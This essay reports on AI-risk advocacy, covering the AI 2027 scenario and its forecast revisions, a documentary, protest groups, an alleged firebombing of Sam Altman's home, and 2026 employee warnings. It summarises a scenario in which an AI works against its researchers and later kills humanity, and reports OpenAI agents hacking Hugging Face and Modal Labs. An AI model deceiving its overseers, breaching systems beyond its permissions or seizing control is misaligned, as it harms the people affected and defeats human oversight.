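Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, led the project. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster. The other two main authors were Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who studies AI chips. They published the scenario in April 2025 through a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

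Scott Alexander, who later reviewed MIRI's book, volunteered to rewrite the drafts of AI 2027. The authors credit him with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones. Lifland said that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its research. China steals one of them in early 2027. Over the rest of the year, the systems improve themselves until they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Researchers notice signs that the latest system is working against them, and someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

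AI 2027 lets the reader choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to a safer design and barely keeps control of its AI.

The authors wrote on the site that the scenario was not a recommendation and that their goal was accuracy. Lifland said they wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were, and partly to show which decisions separated success from failure. They also tried to write a better ending, in which the world had much longer than a few months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the politics realistic, which an essay calling for a long pause doesn't have to do.

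Detail makes a story vivid but less likely to come true. AI 2027 had to give its AI particular goals, for example, and Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors thought the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. In the ending that readers are most likely to remember, a misaligned AI kills all humans. Lifland puts the chance of that at less than 50% even if AI escapes human control, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

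### From a website to the vice president

The website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. An interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast had 166,000 views. Kokotajlo also appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, and with the conservative host Glenn Beck, while team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Many visitors probably didn't finish such a long text, but people who never opened it learned the plot from podcasts and videos.

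The team also has a playable version, a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. Players start in April 2027, just after China has stolen the AI, and decide what the governments and companies do next. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists congressional staff and journalists among past players. The exercise reaches very few people, but a staff member who plays spends an afternoon deciding what to do, which briefings rarely require.

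JD Vance, the American vice president, is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario but hadn't listened to Douthat's recent podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, took Vance's remarks as a sign that he was really thinking about the subject.

Douthat also asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some advocates saw it as a triumph that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Others thought he had taken the story as a warning about losing to China. The plot allows for that reading, since China steals the AI and the committee's main reason for not slowing down is that China is close behind.

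AI 2027 probably made this worse by not asking readers to do anything specific. Its authors wanted to predict events rather than urge action, so a reader in Vance's position finished the story alarmed but with no request to act on. The scenario reached the vice president, but that did not settle the administration's policy, and more than a year later President Trump was promising to encourage superintelligence.

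The team's next scenario does propose a policy. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, *AI 2040: Plan A* shows the United States and China agreeing to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. Lifland said that writing a treaty into a story forces the authors to decide on every rule and how each country would respond to it.

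The *AI 2027* team offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios and $100 for each error found, hoping that critics would respond with scenarios of their own. Some did, but Lifland found the results less exciting than he had hoped, especially given how much attention the original received.

### The year in the title

The authors never said that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), but the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived (the median) was later. The AI Futures Project explained the gap with an example. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest, and any of them would delay AI. None is likely enough to belong in the story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

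1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = about 66%

A story made of the most likely next steps therefore tends to move faster than its authors expect the world to. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* made this point in the month the scenario was published. *AI 2027* itself had made it in a footnote, which was far less prominent than the title.

They have since changed their forecasts several times. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI.

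| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2027 |
| April 2025 (publication) | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is the end of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
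| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In early 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Inc's headline said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although even in the scenario's race ending, people survive until 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that reporters were comparing the old mode with new medians, but admitted that the team had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The team added a note about this to the website only in November 2025. Lifland accepts that the name "AI 2027" made more people fixate on the date than the team expected, though he thinks many also learned that AI could advance quickly, which was part of the point.

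The research pages behind the story had problems too. One critic showed that part of the timelines model predicted AGI within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The team said that the model wasn't meant for very weak starting points and that they relied more on a different method. Another critic, who writes as titotal, found mistakes that led the team to change the model and concede that a graph they had tweeted did not represent its typical output. Few readers would have checked the calculations, but including them made the story look more rigorous than ordinary fiction, so errors in them can make it less persuasive even if they don't change the plot.

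Dated predictions also let people check the authors' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They had also forecast that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, and a YouTube critic thought this underestimated public discontent. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called public salience their biggest error, because their chosen survey showed no progress. They still thought AI had become much more salient, and suspected they had picked a poor measure.

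But in November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. In August even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

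Not everyone agrees with AI 2027's timeline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing.

People who campaign for a pause have an obvious motive to forecast that danger is close. Kokotajlo's record is fairly good evidence that this motive doesn't drive his forecasts, because he pushed his dates back in 2025 even though doing so brought mocking headlines. But journalists may never report a revision, and most readers will remember the title "AI 2027". If 2027 ends without anything resembling the story, opponents will quote the title against other campaigners too, including those who never gave a date.

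### A documentary for people who haven't decided

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* screened at the Sundance and South by Southwest festivals before opening in cinemas on 26 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for his documentary *Navalny*, co-directed the film and is its main character. As he and his wife prepare for a baby, he tries to find out what is going on with AI and whether things will be all right. The producers include Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

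*The AI Doc* has a different messenger from MIRI's book or *AI 2027*. Roher begins unsure what to think, as many viewers do, and the child he is expecting makes the future personal without anyone having to explain exponential growth. He interviews people with a wide range of views, including Yudkowsky. Viewers who distrust campaigners may find this range easier to accept, but they may also leave agreeing with whichever speaker they liked most.

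Two MIRI staff gave interviews for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it. MIRI still ranked the film alongside its own book as a way to alert policymakers and the public. Its March newsletter asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, bring friends, hold viewing parties or book a whole cinema, and said it might help pay for these plans. MIRI reasoned that a strong opening would get the film into more cinemas, keep it running longer and improve its chances of release abroad.

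That is how cinemas work, and MIRI's community had already helped put a book on the bestseller list. But a ticket that a supporter buys for himself adds to the box office without reaching anyone new. The method works only if early sales later draw in people outside the community, or if supporters bring people who would not otherwise have come. Total ticket sales don't distinguish between these groups, so they would be a poor measure of persuasion even if the film were a hit.

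### What two earlier films changed

Advocates who expect films to change policy often cite precedents. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* names five, from *The Day After* in 1983 to *13th* in 2016, as proof that films can make an issue more prominent and mobilise the public, but it doesn't give the size of any effect.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear war from the viewpoint of people in Kansas. Surveys taken before and after the broadcast found little overall change in public opinion on nuclear policy. Many viewers already feared nuclear war, so they learned less from the film than its reputation suggests.

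The film may have mattered more to President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw the film, and the treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is a similar case, though no treaty has followed so far.

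Researchers have more data on the effects of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's climate change campaign. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed people before and after they saw it and found that they came away knowing more about climate change, more worried about it and more willing to cut their emissions. They did not necessarily act on that willingness.

The economist Grant Jacobsen instead studied purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to compensate for their own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. This is good evidence that a film can make people spend money, but he found little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

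Neither researcher measured whether laws changed. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. A film seems able to produce a burst of concern and some immediate action, which a campaign might use if it had a bill ready. The evidence for lasting changes in public behaviour is much weaker.

### Stories about the reader's own life

A film or scenario tells everyone the same story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond more strongly to a story about themselves. Its two experiments used AI to produce the stories, but the stories were about cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI risk.

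Participants first filled in a form about their lives. The system used their answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect them and work out a plot. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes, and whenever they paused, the system suggested a few words that they could accept or ignore. In one story from the funding experiment, the participant faced a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants.

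The researchers randomly assigned other participants to one of two comparison groups. One group read an expert-written story on the same general topic. The other used the writing system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what policies they supported. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

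| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling of closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the typical person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but policy support rose much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the science funding experiment, policy support rose mainly among people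 who knew little about the subject.

If their explanation is right, the method might have little effect on people's general opinion of AI, which has been in the news constantly, and more on their opinion of an unfamiliar proposal such as inspections of data centers. This is a guess, because the experiments covered two other subjects. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, and the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from personal details, the choice of scenario or the act of writing. The expert story about science funding described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it differed from the personal stories in much more than personalisation.

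The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for the funding story working and for it failing. Some could suddenly imagine the consequences, while others thought no one would wait that long with cancer and rejected the story. One participant called a satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The date in *AI 2027* also helped some people imagine the consequences and led others to reject the scenario.

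Some participants became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. A story about a family losing work to AI could likewise leave readers sympathetic to the family but unsure which law would have helped. The plot of *AI 2027* centres on policy decisions, but executives and senior officials make them, and ordinary voters have to imagine their own part in it.

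## Street protest and the danger of violence

A street protest gives ordinary people something to do about AI, which most scenarios and films don't. PauseAI has organised protests since Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. The first was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI now has local groups in many countries, and a separate organisation, PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder.

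PauseAI believes it has already won most of the argument. It says 86% of AI researchers consider the problem of controlling AI real and important, and most of the public wants AI slowed down. It blames the lack of a pause mainly on the race between companies and between countries, because anyone who stops alone gives up money and power to those who continue. It also thinks people, including experts, underestimate how fast AI is improving and find it psychologically hard to take in how bad things could get.

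PauseAI asks for an international pause, and doesn't expect a national one, because of the AI race. It points out that countries have used treaties to ban blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that such treaties usually start with a few countries before others join. These precedents are encouraging but not very close, because nobody expected blinding lasers to let them dominate the world economy, and chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell.

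PauseAI says politicians lack "emotional internalization" of the danger as well as information about it, and protests are meant to address this psychological obstacle. Protests also attract attention and new members, who join local groups and learn to act as amateur lobbyists by emailing politicians, meeting them and staying in touch. A protest can therefore be small, as long as some of the protesters go on to lobby. PauseAI also says that even small protests get very good coverage because the subject is new, an advantage that will probably fade.

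In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI accused Google of breaking a public promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a proper safety report. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint in an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch. They might have signed without the protest, but the protest and the letter complemented each other, and the complaint was narrow enough for anyone to check.

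### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI rules out breaking the law. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore says she "kicked them out". In 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Stop AI cited a poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The group acknowledged that answering a poll takes little commitment, and hoped a blockade would show worried people that they could act. It also hoped to gain the legal freedom to keep blocking the doors. In November 2025, Stop AI made national news when a member of its legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre.

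One person can hold a hunger strike, and it harms only the striker. Reichstadter held one outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025, and Michaël Trazzi, the YouTube interviewer, held another outside Google DeepMind in London. Refusing food is good evidence that someone is sincere. But a company can wait for the striker to give up, and neither company stopped its work.

According to Goldman, Kirchner then allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and afterward disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI alerted the security teams of the major AI companies and issued a public warning, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. The group says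 it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

### A demand with a condition

On 21 March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi organised the march, and Elmore was one of the speakers. The marchers wanted the head of each company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same.

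Estimates of the crowd differ, but all are small. The local television report *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) described "dozens" of protesters, while Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having attended. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the number between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. Some AI-generated coverage included a picture of a dense crowd around a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

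The condition removes the excuse that a company can't stop while its competitors continue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said in January that he would be open to such a pause, which the organisers had asked him for at their protest the previous September. But the condition also makes the promise easy to make, because if "every other lab" includes the Chinese ones, a chief executive can reasonably expect never to have to keep it. Even if every chief executive made the promise, somebody would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped. Trazzi told Campbell that he thought a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it. The promises would be most useful to a government that wanted to negotiate a treaty, because its companies could no longer easily claim that they would never accept one.

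Transformer doubted that such a hedged demand could draw many people. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told it that rich technologists' talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. But the demand did attract the novelist Robin Sloan, who went to the next march, in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praised its elegance and wrote that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general.

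Both views may be right, since a carefully worded demand appeals to the few people who read demands carefully. The turnout doesn't show how many people the hedge put off, because the march was also about frontier AI development, a remote subject for most people. An unconditional call to ban superintelligence might have drawn no more people. An organiser would need to advertise the same march with different demands in similar cities to separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

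Trazzi later changed both the demand and its target. After Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the government to help pace AI development, Trazzi announced a march to City Hall. He wrote in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* that the marchers would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. The new slogan is simpler and addresses people who need votes. But it is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's argument against local pauses, because a company could move its training work to another city.

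### When extremists help moderates

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most extreme members help or harm its moderate ones. Extremists may make moderates look reasonable, or make officials more willing to deal with the moderates. They may also lead the public to blame everyone in the movement.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and about a second group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect. This counts against the hope that MIRI's demand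 for a worldwide halt will make milder rules look moderate, though neither experiment was about AI.

Social Change Lab, which later tested messages about AI, found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The overall increase was small, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the news.

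A moderate group can gain supporters without the cause gaining any. Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests and then rated the protesters' cause. A commenter on *Only law can prevent extinction*, an essay Yudkowsky posted in April 2026, gave the results as standardised differences:

| Protest | Effect on support for the cause | Interpretation |
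|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | +0.25 | The typical reader was more favourable than about 60% of the comparison group |
| Violent | −0.04 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.12) | No detectable effect |

On these figures, violence cancels the benefit of protesting but doesn't clearly cause a backlash. Another commenter objected that such experiments don't capture how violent groups succeed by intimidating people, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works.

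Unrest during the American civil rights movement may have brought moderate groups more money while also helping to elect politicians who opposed them. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that white donors gave much more to moderate black organisations in the late 1960s, as radical groups and riots became more prominent. But the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Counties near nonviolent protests had become 1.6% to 2.5% more Democratic.

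Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to remove a government or an occupying power, a very different goal from regulating an industry. Violent campaigns may also have faced harsher governments to begin with.

Moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only if the public can tell the two groups apart. Few people could confuse Friends of the Earth with Just Stop Oil. But PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune introduced both groups to its readers in a single headline. Elmore expects people to get better at telling peaceful activists from isolated acts of violence as they learn more about AI. Until then, moderates in AI safety are more likely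 to share the blame for violence than to benefit from the contrast.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

FBI Special Agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) describes the attack in a sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*. Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

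Police arrested him there. According to the affidavit, he was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene and a document that opposed AI and listed the names and addresses of executives and investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the document called for killing these executives and investors. One of the document's three parts was about human extinction.

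He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges. The chief federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy.

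Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer, quoted in the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), blamed a mental health crisis and said his client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. Later that month a judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout.

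The latest court report, ABC7 News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), describes a hearing on 8 July. The defendant's lawyer said that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

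Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reported that the two had no known connection to Moreno-Gama.

### How the groups responded

PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said that none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had held no role and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Because PauseAI disclosed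 the embarrassing deletion itself, nobody else could reveal it as a cover-up.

Stop AI said that he had also joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators firmly said yes, and he stopped posting.

Elmore was travelling to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebombing. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some of the group's members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought it made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

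### Whether warnings invite violence

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said some of the talk was irresponsible and had consequences, according to Gizmodo's *The AI doomers who are playing with fire*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, acknowledged to Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but thought that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be radicalised by hearing that extinction is imminent, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

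Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that killing one of them would save billions of lives. But the evidence that warnings lead people to act on this reasoning consists of one alleged attack and one reported threat. Millions of people have watched videos or read books about AI extinction, so if the warnings radicalise people, they do so very rarely. No message test of a few thousand people could detect an effect that rare. A campaign might still give the risk a lot of weight, because even one killing would be terrible.

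The defence's account of psychosis also leaves open how much the warnings mattered. A very ill person can find a reason for violence in almost anything, which makes the warnings look less important, but Weiss-Blatt is most worried about vulnerable people. Moreno-Gama also had other influences. According to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with podcast hosts before the attack, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024 and who became a folk hero to some people online.

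Transformer blamed the movement for raising the alarm about extinction before it had built a coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. PauseAI likewise argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer's best evidence is the climate movement, which told the public for decades that the stakes were existential without leading to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

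The theory is plausible, but Moreno-Gama is a poor example of it. He had found a group that offered him marches, petitions and meetings with politicians, and he took part in none of them. If he did what prosecutors say, he did it despite having a lawful outlet. Such outlets may still have restrained other people, but those cases would go unreported.

In passages that commenters quoted, Yudkowsky defended speaking openly, writing that it would be a silly way for everyone to die if nobody dared to talk about the danger. If the warning is true, withholding it protects a few executives from a small risk but leaves everyone, including them, exposed to a much larger one. People give accurate warnings about polluted water and dangerous drugs even though someone might attack the company responsible. This defence depends on the warning being accurate, so it is weaker for claims of near-certain extinction,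 which many people in the field dispute, than for the claim that extinction is possible.

AI companies also can't easily object to the subject itself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that he signed the 2023 extinction statement.

### Tone and the ask after the attack

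In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners could have written that sentence innocently, but it creates urgency without naming an action, so readers have to decide for themselves what to do. A warning that ends with a specific request, such as asking a representative to support a particular bill, leaves less room for that. Such requests also help win votes, so a campaign loses nothing by including one.

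Campaigners can also explain why violence would not work. Yudkowsky argued that only law can prevent extinction, because if one company closed, its researchers would move to others. PauseAI's account of the race implies the same. But some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy with arguments about effectiveness, which can sound as if murder would be acceptable if it worked. It seems best to say plainly that violence is wrong, as PauseAI did, and then explain why it would also fail.

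A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. A little over two weeks later, clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down", and the center parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He could have said that just as bluntly without seeming to call for arson. MIRI's call for military strikes is harder to protect from misreading, because a critic can easily quote the strikes without the treaty they would enforce. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk, defends the call as governments enforcing a policy they have already established, and rejects lawless violence.

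RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) suggested that campaigners may need to tone down talk of extinction, but doing so might not remove much of the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, noted that the people on Instagram who cheered the attack were members of the general public with no link to AI safety. Transformer also reported that safety advocates condemned the attack while strangers joked about a bail fund. Much of that anger seems to be about billionaires, and a campaign about jobs could add to it as easily as one about extinction. Campaigners have a strong incentive to provoke anger because it was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. They would be safer directing it at a law or a company's decision than at a named executive.

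Moderators need rules for the people who respond badly anyway. Stop AI's ban on discussing violence kept such talk off its forum, but it also led Moreno-Gama to go quiet, so nobody there knew what he was thinking. People who knew Kirchner did more when he disappeared. The essay *You can't trust violence* describes how its writer, an advocate worried about extinction, phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.

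## Warnings from AI company employees in 2026

The warnings that drew the most attention in 2026 came from people who build AI. By 20 September, 69% of American adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. No book or film about AI risk had reached a comparable share of Americans.

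### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman calling it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He said it forced OpenAI to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

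The signatories warned that AI companies may soon automate their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, a request Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

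Mowshowitz thought the statement's wording was masterful because it went about as far as it could without losing signatories. The statement asks for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. It uses "pacing" where earlier campaigns used "pause", and it does not state how bad the worst outcome could be.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August, and Diario TI found 1,386 on 6 October. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of them. But The Decoder pointed out that the signatories didn't agree with each other, which is the usual price of a text that many people can sign.

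### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Late on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

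Coxon was mostly addressing his former colleagues. He ended the full thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, by urging researchers at AI labs to use the moment to demand different conditions. He thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on pacing AI development. He added that preventing a global race might require a major sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

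The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, so nearly everyone who saw it was outside its intended audience. The researchers he addressed show little sign of having been persuaded. *Pacing the Frontier* gained only 62 signatories between 2 August and 6 October, though most people willing to sign had probably done so in July.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. His reply was unusual, because companies usually dispute what a departing critic says, and it gave reporters a second, more senior source who still worked at Anthropic.

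The Associated Press had reported the story by 10 September (Huamani, 2026), and Coxon was soon giving interviews on national news. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. The governors of Maryland and California, both possible presidential candidates, announced AI measures within two weeks.

Coxon's interview with Axios, published as *Scoop* (2026), was more measured than his thread. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Few people who saw the original post probably read the interview.

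### Why this one spread

Other insiders had already given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying it was not pursuing superintelligence responsibly. The economist Noah Smith lists several others in his newsletter, Noahpinion, and says he does not know why Coxon's resignation drew so much more attention.

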